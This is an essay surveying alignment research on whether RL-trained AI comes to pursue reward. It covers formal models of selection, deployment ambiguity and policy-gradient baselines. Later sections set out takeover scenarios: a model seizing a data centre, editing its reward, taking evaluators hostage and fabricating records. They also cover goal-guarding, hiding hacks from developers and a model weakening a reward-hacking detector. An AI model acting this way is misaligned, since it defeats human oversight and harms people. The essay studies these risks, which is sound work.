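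Christiano's objection is harder to answer. He argued that avoiding some situations protects the goal of completing tasks only if reward agrees with task completion everywhere else, which is an extremely strong condition. An agent can avoid one conspicuous blueberry, but it can't avoid every faulty test or careless reviewer, and each gives a slight advantage to systems that think about the grader. Byrnes agreed that this is true, other things being equal, but noted that other parts of a training method, such as regularisation (a penalty on some features of the network), can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

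Turner is right that selection for reward does not by itself show that a system will pursue reward, and the CoinRun agents support this. Christiano is right that the task and the grader's judgement of it seldom coincide. Turner's argument is therefore strongest late in the chain. The judgement and the stored number hardly ever differ in ordinary training, so training puts almost no pressure on a network to represent the number separately.

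### The selection model and its priors

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines both kinds of consideration in one forecasting method. A motive becomes more influential to the extent that the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris call this its fitness. Everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to form belongs to an "implicit prior". They suggest one way to measure influence in a given situation c, which is to remove the motive from the network and see how much its choices change:

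influence = KL( π_without(· | c) ‖ π(· | c) )

Here π is the probability distribution over the model's actions, π_without is that distribution after the removal, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The method has been compared loosely to Bayesian inference. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a motive to pass tests is 50 times as likely to take hold as a motive to get a high score, and that selection then favours the high-score motive by a factor of 10. The motive to pass tests is still five times as likely, so the motive that selection favours most is not always the most likely to be learned.

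In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Reward-seekers and schemers can both earn the maximum, and so can an agent with a *kludge*, a collection of narrower motives. The kludge might combine a wish to pass every test, including the faulty ones, with a wish to please the reward model. An agent with these motives would earn as much as one that wanted reward itself, even though it had no goal concerning reward.

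A kludge is at a disadvantage on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose developers add a new kind of task, graded in a new way, that the agent has no habit for. If the agent can work out what the grader rewards, a general motive to earn reward will produce a good answer at once, and the update will strengthen that motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with language models, which learn general patterns of text as well as memorise passages, because a general pattern helps in many more places. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one narrow motive for each would be enough.

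A goal that works everywhere might also take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that people who argue from simplicity usually consider the goal alone, not the whole configuration of weights that acts on it. "Get a high score" is short, but a system that pursues it also has to work out what earns a high score on each task. They see a separate reason to expect schemers, which is that a huge number of long-term goals would lead a system to seek reward in training.

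A system is more likely to learn a target that applies across many tasks, which favours signals from the point in the reward process where different tasks come together. Tests, reviewers and reward models produce very different evidence, but each leads to a judgement, which the training software turns into a number. A system that pursues good judgements or high numbers can use one goal for all its tasks, whereas one that pursues passing tests needs another goal for essays. The return and the update come after the stored number but are no more general, so generality doesn't favour them over it.

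### A toy model of many tasks

Turner had conceded that a broad curriculum might favour thinking about reward. Solving mazes and writing sonnets would both strengthen that habit, while a habit specific to mazes would gain only from mazes. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of such reasoning, s the average reward with it and l the average reward without it, the expected reward is

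R = p s + (1 − p) l

Training changes one underlying parameter for each of the three quantities, and an S-shaped curve converts each parameter into a value between 0 and 1. With a single task, the slope of R with respect to the parameter for p is p(1 − p)(s − l), and the slope with respect to the parameter for l is (1 − p) l(1 − l).

Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.8 and l is 0.4, so that reasoning about reward is rare but helps a lot. The first slope is about 0.004 and the second about 0.24. If both parameters have the same learning rate, training at first improves the ordinary skill about 60 times as strongly as it encourages reasoning about reward. The ordinary skill may then catch up before the reasoning becomes common, which would remove the reasoning's advantage.

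More tasks can reverse this. Suppose there are 100 similar tasks, a tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between them, and ordinary skills don't transfer at all. The pushes towards reasoning about reward add up to about 0.4, while each ordinary skill still gets 0.24. *Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, in which transfer depended on how similar two tasks were, showed the same pattern.

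These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. They also assume that both ways of working could eventually reach a perfect score, that getting better at one does not improve the other, and that effects from different tasks add up. *Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on language models to test them. One commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn, and observed that transfer alone does not distinguish reward-seeking from other skills, since arithmetic is useful in many tasks too.

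The model also does not specify which link a reward-seeker would pursue. In reply to questions from Byrnes, its author explained that it does not distinguish between a system that works out what the grader wants and one that works out what will update its weights, or what number is in a particular memory location. It therefore supports the claim that diverse training favours some general goal late in the chain, but not any particular one.

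*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) shows that reinforcement can carry a general habit into cases where the system never practised it. The models were pretrained on a corpus in which rules sometimes change, so the right decision is sometimes to switch from the usual action to another. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Across runs, how often a model had tried switching at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole had learned to switch mattered much more. This habit was unrelated to reward as a goal, so the experiment supports only the assumption about transfer.

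### Needless reasoning and the pull of pretraining

Other pressures favour earlier links. A system that reasons "passing the tests will raise my score, the score will enter the training data, and the data will change my weights" takes the same action as one that just tries to pass the tests, but takes longer to reach it. If training rewards quick answers, or if shorter reasoning uses less capacity, training may favour the shorter route. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that pressure for speed might favour narrow habits over both reward-seeking and scheming, and reward-seeking over scheming. A system with a remote goal could avoid the extra reasoning by relying on habits most of the time, though it would then have to recognise when to override them.

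They also describe how a means can turn into an end. A schemer seeks reward for the sake of some long-term goal, but training may never require it to do anything except get reward. The long-term goal could then fade, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. Likewise, if a system wants its weights to change in its favour, and raising its score always achieves this, it could lose that aim and end up wanting the score itself. The process could then continue until the system wants to pass tests. The only obvious obstacles are that some tasks have no tests and a few tests are wrong.

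The model's starting point may outweigh all of these considerations. Mallen and Shlegeris note that pretraining still has a large influence on how current language models behave after reinforcement learning. The experiment with changing rules shows this influence. When the pretraining corpus contained a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer in the corpus, the models switched too seldom for training to reward it, so reinforcement learning strengthened the existing habit and left the models worse than they would have been without it.

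Chance early in training can have a similar effect. A model that tries a crude hack and gets caught may never try a subtler version that would have gone undetected. Mallen and Shlegeris think this dependence on history is plausible, and that their method will not predict motives well if the dependence is strong. They expect pretraining to have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning, but the tendency for means to become ends may not weaken.

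In May 2026 Mallen described a larger omission from the selection model, the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation. These might be the main source of the AI's motives. Much human motivation comes from culture rather than natural selection, and Mallen expects AI systems that share memories and communicate with each other to develop motives in a similar way while in use. Mallen still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term.

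### What people want

Much of this dispute relies on a comparison with people, whose brains also seem to learn partly by reinforcement. Someone who enjoys a pizza might want the pizza, the pleasure of eating it, or the brain signal that strengthens the habit. Ngo argued that people barely care about the signal. Turner thinks people mainly come to want things in the world, such as their dogs' welfare, and that this is why most would not choose a life of artificial stimulation.

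Pleasure complicates the claim that people don't pursue reward. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry. So people seem to want something closer to the reward signal than pizza is, although Turner doubts that pleasure and the signal are the same thing. In academic slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx traces the difficulty to theorists wanting reward to be both a simple, innate signal for updating behaviour and the basic thing a person tries to achieve. People may pursue reward in the second sense but not in the first.

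An AI could have its own equivalent of pleasure. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "wireheader", a system that cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to success, much as happiness is tied to success in people. It would act like a reward-seeker most of the time, but would accept a machine that produced these patterns directly. The patterns neither cause the weight update nor result from it, so they are not a link in the reward process.

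Christiano thinks the human case is very weak evidence. Brains do much besides reinforcement learning, and Christiano doubts that reinforcement explains the fear of death or the desire for one's children to succeed. Evolution could have used reinforcement learning as one component and still given people many other goals. Christiano put this in terms of probabilities. Let E be the fact that people care about the outside world. The support that E gives to the view that reinforcement learners usually don't care about reward is

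P(E | they usually don't) / P(E | they usually do)

If the denominator is 0.8, this ratio can be at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. (Christiano's comment gives the 80% for the other hypothesis, but the limit of 1.25 follows only if the 80% is the denominator.) Because brains and neural networks differ in many ways, Christiano ultimately estimated that the comparison should change the odds about AI by less than 10%.

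Turner put the denominator at about 0.2, which would allow a ratio of up to 5. The disagreement is over whether evolution would have had to give people goals beyond reward. Turner imagined an ancestor who cared only about the rewarding feelings of eating, having sex and watching a son being born. The best way to get these feelings was to do the things themselves, so the ancestor might have left as many descendants as anybody else. A commenter asked whether such a person would die to save their children. Turner agreed that this counted somewhat against the story, perhaps by a factor of two.

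Byrnes offers a mechanism that could explain both sides of human behaviour. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug although it would be highly rewarding. In the terms of *Reward Function Design*, the drug would score highly on their reward function but scores poorly on their learned sense of what is valuable, which controls the decision. This is possible because they have never taken the drug, so their values have not adjusted to it. If they had taken it several times, their values would have moved towards it. Some people who are addicted take medicine that blocks the drug's effects, and so edit their own reward function to agree with their values.

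Other human desires remain stable even though experience seems to contradict them. Evolution could build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the belief that one is somewhere in the room. If only the sight triggered a negative reward, fear might at first spread to the belief because the two situations are similar, but the brain would soon learn that an unseen spider carries no penalty. People would then feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward signal, and it doesn't last. In upstream generalisation, a learned predictor feeds into the reward itself. It treats the belief as similar to the sight and triggers a real penalty, so the fear persists. An agent that learns this way ends up wanting a loose collection of things that resemble what the reward function originally detected.

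A test suite rewards only passed tests, not things that resemble them, so it involves no upstream generalisation of this kind, and continued training should remove any desire that passing tests doesn't satisfy. A reward model is closer to the brain's arrangement. It learns from people's judgements of some answers and extends them to answers nobody has read, and its scores enter the training data as real reward. A system trained on it could therefore acquire a stable desire for whatever the reward model treats as similar to a good answer. Byrnes warns that if training fits an agent's desires too closely to its reward function, the agent will exploit the function's errors, but if training stops too early, those desires will depend on whatever happened to come first.

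## What "reward" means when an episode may never be used for training

Once developers deploy an AI system, they may train on a few of its episodes or on none. A coding agent that cares about working programs can carry on as before, but it is unclear what an agent that aims at the reward number recorded in the training data would do in an episode that will have no such number.

Ngo objected that "reward" has no obvious meaning outside training. Ngo argued that if developers deployed a reward-seeking system without intending to reward it, the system would mainly try to persuade them to add the episode to the training data. Christiano replied that developers already train on random samples of deployment, so the reward for an episode that might be sampled is whatever it would earn if the developers picked it. Cotra agreed, and found it easy to imagine an AI system asking itself what that reward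 would be.

### Three goals

Let a be what the agent does in an episode and R the reward that the grader would give. Let D be 1 if the episode enters the training data and 0 if it doesn't. "Getting reward" could then mean at least three things:

- *Recorded reward*, E[D × R | a], where an episode that never enters the data counts as zero.
- *Reward if sampled*, E[R | a, D = 1], where only the episodes that enter the data count.
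- *Entry into the data*, P(D = 1 | a), whatever the reward turns out to be.

If developers pick 1% of episodes at random, expected recorded reward is always a hundredth of expected reward if sampled, so both goals favour the same actions. The goal of entry favours no action, because nothing the agent does affects whether the episode is picked. The three goals call for different behaviour only when the agent can influence which episodes the developers use. It could easily have that influence, since Christiano expected developers to be especially likely to train on episodes in which a deployed system had behaved badly.

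Reward if sampled also has two versions. The formula above gives the *conditional* version, which is the expected reward across only the situations in which the episode is sampled. The *counterfactual* version, E[R | a, do(D = 1)], is the expected reward if the episode were scored whatever the situation. Suppose developers sample only the repairs that users complain about. An agent that aims at conditional reward would always prepare for an annoyed user, even if most users are satisfied, while one that aims at counterfactual reward would prepare for the usual user.

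Research on *monitored* decision processes, in which an agent cannot always see its reward, uses the counterfactual definition of reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, because the agent still receives the reward that it can't see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if the agent can never observe the reward for some action, it cannot learn from experience whether that action is the best or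 the worst available. The paper's algorithm handles this by assigning the action the lowest possible reward.

Designers can also use conditional reward on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted an AI that answers questions without trying to manipulate its readers. In their design, software occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, the AI gets zero reward and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. All its reward therefore comes from answers that nobody reads, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design as two copies of the world, with the AI's reward depending only on the copy in which the answer goes unread.

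Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when its predictions were hidden, and it gave the same answers when they were published, which made them wrong. Because it had no information about which case it was in, the experiment shows what conditional reward trains a system to do, but not what a system that could tell the difference would want.

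### An agent that must misbehave to be sampled

Ngo offered a harder case, in which developers credibly tell an agent that they will not train on its data unless it misbehaves badly. Ngo argued that an agent that maximises reward conditional on appearing in training would misbehave just enough to get its episode into the data. Christiano replied that the misbehaviour would then earn a low reward, so gradient descent would discourage it. The agent would learn to ignore its effect on sampling and to act well on the assumption that the episode will be used for training. Christiano agreed that the resulting behaviour is hard to summarise in a sentence, but thought it clear that training would teach the agent not to give up reward for a higher chance of being sampled.

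Suppose compliance earns a reward of 1 and enters the training data 1% of the time, while misbehaviour earns 0.2 and always enters the data. An agent whose goal is expected recorded reward misbehaves, because it expects 0.2 from misbehaviour and 0.01 from compliance. An agent whose goal is reward if sampled complies, because compliance then earns 1 and misbehaviour 0.2. An agent that wants only to enter the data misbehaves, because misbehaviour is always recorded.

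To see which behaviour training reinforces, suppose the agent chooses each action half the time. Of 1,000 episodes, 500 are compliant and 500 are misbehaviour. Only 5 of the compliant episodes enter the data, but all 500 episodes of misbehaviour do. The average reward in the data is (5 × 1 + 500 × 0.2) / 505, or about 0.208. The table gives the total multiplier on each action under several versions of the policy-gradient update. With only two actions, a negative total for one makes the other more likely.

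| Version of the update | Total for compliance | Total for misbehaviour | More likely afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 5 × 1 = 5 | 500 × 0.2 = 100 | Misbehaviour |
| Average sampled reward as baseline | 5 × 0.792 = 3.96 | 500 × (−0.0079) = −3.96 | Compliance |
| No baseline, but every reward lowered by 1 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 500 × (−0.8) = −400 | Compliance |
| No baseline, compliance never sampled | 0 | 500 × 0.2 = 100 | Misbehaviour |
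| Average as baseline, compliance never sampled | 0 | 500 × 0 = 0 | Neither |

Training without a baseline favours misbehaviour, just as maximising recorded reward would. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes training favour compliance instead, as Christiano predicted. This result does not depend on the exact numbers, because when there are two actions and both sometimes enter the training data, subtracting the average always favours the action that would get the higher reward if sampled.

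The third version shows why Ngo remarked in the same thread that the zero point of reward is arbitrary. Lowering every reward by 1 doesn't change which behaviour the grader prefers, but it reverses the direction of the update, because staying out of the data is now better than entering it with a negative score.

In Ngo's own case, compliance never enters the data, so reward if sampled is undefined for it. An agent that considers only actions for which this reward is defined has to misbehave, as Ngo concludes. Counterfactual reward is still 1 for compliance and 0.2 for misbehaviour, so an agent with that goal complies. Training with the average reward as a baseline favours neither action. If the agent could choose between mild misbehaviour that earns 0.5 and severe misbehaviour that earns 0.2, this training would favour the mild version but still not directly reinforce compliance.

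Christiano's reply can still hold in this case if the baseline comes from another source. Suppose a critic learned to predict a reward of 0.9 while compliant episodes were still included in the training data. Misbehaviour with a reward of 0.2 would then have an advantage of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and training would discourage it. The effect would fade as the critic learned from the new data and its estimate fell towards 0.2.

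### Why the baseline matters here

In ordinary training, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward does not change the average update. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) traces this to the same fact that decoupled approval relies on, which is that ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. When the agent's behaviour affects which episodes enter the data, the average over those episodes is generally not zero. Adding the same amount to every reward then strengthens whichever behaviour enters the data most often.

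Han and Hu study a related problem that occurs in real training systems. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the learner corrects for the difference by weighting each sample. To keep extreme weights from dominating the update, developers often cap them or discard the samples. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the update, much as it does in the example. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect but can leave a bias if the learner weights each token separately.

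The learner could also correct for the sampling directly. If it knows that compliance has a 1% chance of entering the data, it can multiply each compliant episode by 100. The five compliant episodes then count for 500 and the misbehaviour still counts for 100, so training favours compliance without any baseline. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse such weights for data that come from a policy other than the one being trained. They warn that weights for whole episodes typically become exponentially more variable as episodes get longer, which makes them impractical for language models. Weights also can't help with behaviour that never appears in the data. Cao and colleagues also find that shifting a baseline by a constant can make a learner more cautious about behaviour that its data barely cover. Similarly, in the example, any baseline below about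 0.19 favours the misbehaviour that fills the data.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tested how agents learn when they can choose whether to see their reward. In the simulation, a robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It saw these rewards only if it asked somebody to monitor it, and asking lowered its total reward by 0.2. The best policy was to learn how to water and then stop asking.

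The experimenters tried three ways of handling the missing rewards. One agent counted them as zero and asked for monitoring all the time. A second learned only from the rewards it saw, and asked for monitoring when it watered plants. A third used a separate network to predict the missing rewards and soon stopped asking. Counting a missing reward as zero resembles the goal of recorded reward, and predicting it resembles the goal of counterfactual reward. All three agents faced the same task and used the same kind of network, so the difference in behaviour came from the learning rule. In other tests, the predictions were wrong in places where the agent could never see its reward, which led to undesirable behaviour. A system that aims at counterfactual reward likewise depends on its guess about what a grader would think.

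### The copied model

In some situations, it is unclear what guessing the reward would mean. In Ngo's thread, Turner asked Christiano to imagine an AI that copies its network to a server elsewhere before the original lab blows up. The memory that held the reward no longer exists, and no algorithm is training the copy. Turner asked what reward means for this episode, and what it would mean to have sampled the episode.

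Recorded reward will be zero whatever the copy does, unless a new record that the copy sets up for itself also counts. Counterfactual reward depends on which imaginary situation is chosen. In one, the lab still exists and its graders evaluate the escaped AI. In another, the new server's owner decides to train the copy and applies their own standards. Nothing in the AI's training would have favoured one reading over the other.

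Christiano accepted that reward is ambiguous in cases like this, and that an AI might deliberately steer towards them. But a typical deployment episode is different because a real random draw could have come out the other way. Turner agreed that the question makes sense for something like a language model trained as a research assistant, and had wanted to know whether Christiano thought it made sense in general. Christiano also listed other ways a system might extend the idea of reward, such as basing it on the physical machinery or on what gradient descent selects.

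### Where an episode ends

A system that cares about the reward for an episode also needs some idea of when the episode ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, that developers have decided to reward at the end. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training punishes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update could respond to anything later, and it may be much shorter.

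The two can differ in unexpected ways. Carlsmith describes an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Suppose the developers call each day an episode. A basic policy-gradient method learns to take the point, because the gift from yesterday is the same whatever the agent does today. But Krueger and co-authors found in 2020 that Q-learning, which was also set up to ignore later episodes, sometimes learned to give. In one set of results, two of five agents chose to give almost 90% of the time. An agent that gives today probably gave yesterday too, so the 10 points it receives today raise the value Q-learning assigns to giving.

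Ngo argued that training never reinforces attempts to get reward in other episodes. The experiment shows that whether it does depends on the algorithm. Developers can also extend the incentive across episodes by accident, for instance by training many agents on a series of games and keeping the one that does best in the last game.

A system may also care about a longer period than training requires. Carlsmith's example is an agent that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time, and either goal might earn the same reward.

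### Acting as if in training

A reward-seeker in deployment may be unsure whether the current episode will be used for training. Mallen's post on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research describes two ways it could respond. A *conditioning* system always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against it, and imagines the most likely way that could be true. A *non-conditioning* system gives less weight to its desire for reward when it thinks training is less likely, so its other motives have more influence.

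Suppose that checking a repair carefully would add 0.3 to the reward, and that the agent also slightly prefers to finish early, which it values at 0.05. A conditioning agent always checks. A non-conditioning agent that sees a 10% chance of being in training values the check at 0.03, which is less than 0.05, so it skips the check. If it slightly preferred careful work instead, it would act on that preference in deployment.

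Training gives some reason to expect conditioning, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has left training will try less hard and lose reward. Mallen thinks this pressure may be weak. If the agent is surer that it has been deployed during real deployment than it ever was during training, training never tests how it acts when it is that sure. Mallen also distinguishes this question from the one Christiano answered, which was whether a system would give up reward to make training on the episode more likely. Mallen asks how much the system wants reward compared with everything else it wants.

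### Reward beyond the episode

An AI that wants reward might want it only for the current episode, or for every copy of the model that shares its weights. A March 2026 analysis compares these possibilities for systems that want reward for its own sake. It calls them *on-episode* and *beyond-episode* reward-seeking.

The wider goal may come more naturally early in reinforcement learning, because internet text refers to an AI model by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual, and developers train models to have a consistent character. The analysis cites one transcript as weak evidence. Researchers built a model that hacked its rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects reward hacking. The model looked for ways to weaken the detector, although nobody would apply it to that episode.

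Further training may discourage the wider goal if episodes affect one another. For instance, developers might reward a model separately for honestly reporting how it did a task. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that had used a hack might hide it so that the developers wouldn't fix the fault and later copies could use it too, but it would then score badly on the report. Similarly, if several copies work on one program and each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others loses reward. If episodes never affect one another, this pressure is weak or absent.

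A beyond-episode reward-seeker could keep training from changing its goal by *goal-guarding*, which means behaving in training as if it wanted only on-episode reward. It would be helped by the understanding of how developers evaluate it that any reward-seeker needs. But training constantly offers opportunities to help other copies, which would tempt it to reveal its wider goal, whereas an AI that wanted paperclips would find nothing in training worth that risk. Beyond-episode and on-episode reward-seeking are also so similar that a small change to the weights might turn one into the other, so training could change the system's goal before it learned to protect it.

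Among these reward-seekers in near-future deployments, the analysis tentatively gives 55% to on-episode reward-seeking and 45% to beyond-episode reward-seeking (25% with goal-guarding and 20% without). These percentages are judgements, not measurements. The reasons given for favouring the on-episode kind are that near-future models will probably be poor at goal-guarding, have an easily changed sense of self, and have at least some interaction between their training episodes. The analysis also mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified partly with that one conversation.

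The balance could also shift after training. A slight move towards the wider goal hardly changes what the system does within a single episode, so an on-episode reward-seeker would have little reason to resist it. Many such moves could accumulate through notes passed between copies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* connects this drift with the original problem. If seeking reward no longer makes sense in deployment, that alone may prompt the kind of reflection that Mallen expects to reshape an AI's motives, and a single copy that arrives at an ambitious goal might spread it to the others. Developers could make the meaning of reward clearer by continuing to train during deployment, or by telling the AI what they would reward. Telling it works only if the AI believes them, and it may stop believing them if it finds that they have lied about rewards before.

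## Whether the choice of target changes the danger

Christiano accepted that "reward" can be ambiguous after deployment, but thought this made little difference to safety. As far as Christiano could tell, nearly every way of extending the idea beyond training would lead a capable system to seize power. If the system cares about people's evaluations, it can take control of what the evaluators see. If it cares about something later in the chain, such as the stored number, it can also get rid of the evaluators and enter the numbers itself. This view could be called the *convergence claim*, since it holds that taking control of the reward process serves any target late in the chain.

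Christiano was much less sure that training would produce such a system than he was of this claim about what it would do. He thought there was about a 50% chance that systems would come to seek reward before they were good enough to replace people in alignment research.

### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, with people providing much of the feedback. Cotra assumes that Magma keeps increasing Alex's abilities at least until its models could defeat all of humanity, that the training method works well enough to get that far, and that Magma makes sure Alex behaves well from day to day but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra does not claim that the first and last assumptions are true, but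 uses them to work out what would happen without greater care. If all three hold, Cotra considers an AI takeover more likely than not.

While people are in control, Alex gets the most reward by making its work look as good as possible, which sometimes means misleading them. Magma then deploys a huge number of copies of Alex to do research. The copies work much faster than people, and some of their research goes into running more and better copies, so Magma's staff soon lose track of what the copies are doing. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they have to base rewards on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

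As long as people set the rewards, Alex cannot always get the maximum. Training improves Alex only if better results earn more than worse ones, and people also make mistakes. If Alex had secure control, it could give itself the maximum every time. In symbols, let H be the reward that Alex expects under human control, M the maximum, F the reward after a failed attempt to take control, and p the chance of success. An attempt has the higher expected reward when

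pM + (1 − p)F > H, which means p > (H − F) / (M − F)

If M is 1, H is 0.9 and F is 0, Alex should try once its chance of success exceeds 90%. Cotra expects that chance to keep rising as Alex's copies surpass human abilities.

Cotra then applies this to different meanings of "reward". If Alex cares about the number in Magma's data centre, it could seize the building, edit the number, and fight off anyone who tried to replace it with a very negative one. If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it could fabricate all the records they see, or change their beliefs with drugs or brain surgery. Some of these goals would be harder to achieve than others, but Cotra expects a powerful enough system to gain from taking control for most of them.

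Cotra uses a different argument to reach the same conclusion for a system that does not care about reward. Training might leave Alex with a complicated set of other motives, and Alex could pursue them more freely, whatever they were, if people were unable to retrain it. Moral scruples might limit the damage, but Cotra thinks they would have to be extreme to make Alex leave people fully in control. This part of the argument is weaker because it requires motives that extend beyond the current task. A habit of closing brackets, for example, would give an agent no reason to avoid retraining.

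Another participant in Ngo's thread defended the focus on reward as a useful simplification. The participant argued that if even a system that just maximises reward would take over, developers should worry more about a system that pursues some correlate of reward, because they have less control over that correlate. Cotra agreed, and called reward-seeking the best case among systems that plan strategically. Ngo strongly disagreed, because a system might learn human values instead. Cotra conceded that "best case" was an oversimplification and that developers could get lucky in this way. The convergence claim therefore does not cover the start of the chain, where a system wants what its developers want.

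### Targets that might not lead to lasting control

Ngo also described four targets late in the chain that might lead a system to interfere with its training without holding on to power:

- If it wants the highest share of the possible reward, it might rewrite the training algorithm so that only one step counts, get a perfect reward for that step, and stop.
- If it wants to avoid low rewards on the particular computers that trained it, it might destroy those computers and stop.
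- If it wants to impress the critic, the network that estimates future reward, it might rewrite the critic to always give a high output and stop.
- If it wants high reward for itself in this episode, it might seek power but never copy itself, and eventually lose coherence.

Ngo did not think any of these especially likely, but meant them to show that earning reward by doing tasks is very different from earning it by taking over the training set-up, and that getting from one to the other requires a specific hypothesis.

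Christiano answered that all four systems would still seize power and do something bad in deployment, even if they did not care about keeping power. Developers would then train against the behaviour, but they could correct a system only if it stopped after taking over a data centre, not if it kept control. Training may therefore eliminate the brief takeovers and leave a system that takes power and keeps it. Christiano considered this the main reason to trust the conclusion. Ngo replied that training against a handful of real takeover attempts would have very little effect compared with the rest of training, and might teach a system only a narrow rule, such as "don't take over data centres".

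A later argument by Mallen weakens Ngo's reply. In a May 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen expects reward-seekers and similar systems to learn from very few examples, because they already try to work out what earns reward and only need to update a belief about it. But learning what developers punish leaves the system's goal unchanged. Suppose Magma gives Alex a reward of −10 for a failed takeover. In the formula above, F falls from 0 to −10, and the chance of success that Alex requires rises from 90% to about 99.1%, so Alex will wait longer. Cotra similarly expects punishment to make Alex more patient, since nobody can punish a takeover that succeeds before anyone notices it.

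Even if Ngo's first system were patient, it could still stop after its single perfect step. It would have a reason to keep power only if somebody could undo its success later. In Carlsmith's example, a system that wants some number in a database never to be edited would have a reason to hold power indefinitely, even if the number records the reward for one short episode. Carlsmith therefore advises caution about changing the rewards of earlier episodes, because this could teach a system to guard them. Yet one ordinary safety measure in Cotra's story is to find bad behaviour that earned a good reward and change the reward to a large negative value.

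Two neighbouring measurement points can therefore lead to different dangers. A system that pursues the number only at the moment the learner reads it has nothing left to protect afterwards, while a system that pursues the same number in storage has to protect it for as long as the storage exists.

### Mixtures of habits

Christiano conceded that targets far upstream, such as a mixture of habits and narrow aims, do not lead to takeover in the same way. One participant gave the example of an AI counsellor that tries to get to know its clients, an aim far upstream of anybody's opinion of its work. The explanation in the thread was that developers can easily detect and correct such a system, though the correction might push it towards one of the more dangerous targets. Christiano also thought that a system that truly optimises reward would not get much more reward than various mixtures of habits,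 so it is hard to predict which of them training will produce.

Mallen's January 2026 post for Redwood Research also treats rote habits, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, as less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and are less likely to combine into coherent behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances. But a mixture of motives can be dangerous even if each one is narrow. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some mixtures would lead a system to take over the world when it got the chance, while others would produce much the same behaviour in deployment as in training.

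### Honest tests

Cotra's argument applies to systems that can overpower humanity. Before that stage, small differences between targets may determine whether developers find out that anything is wrong. In an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer a system high reward for bad behaviour to see whether it accepts. Carlsmith, who credits Holden Karnofsky with the idea, contrasts this with a trap, which deceives the system about its situation, for instance by making it think it could escape. An advanced system might recognise traps. It could even wait for a sign that would be too expensive to produce just for a test, such as the factoring of an extremely large number, an example Cotra repeats from Christiano. An honest test avoids this problem by giving the system a reason to reveal its target.

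In one version, the experimenters give the system control over every part of the process that determines its reward and watch whether it sets the reward to the maximum. This might also help show which signal the system pursues, since they could see whether it changes the grader's verdict, the stored number or the log. In another version, they give it credible evidence that dishonest or harmful behaviour will earn more reward in the current episode.

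Suppose sabotage earns a reward of 1 in the test and honest work earns 0.7, and the system knows that its developers will not deploy a model that commits sabotage. Mallen expects a reward-seeker to commit sabotage, because it cares about the reward in this episode and not about what happens to it afterwards. An influence-seeker, which wants to remain in control of the AI's behaviour, should do the honest work. The two may have behaved identically throughout training, when getting high reward was also the way to survive. Mallen thinks a system with that history might naturally come to avoid anything that would get it removed, whether or not the developers use reward to remove it.

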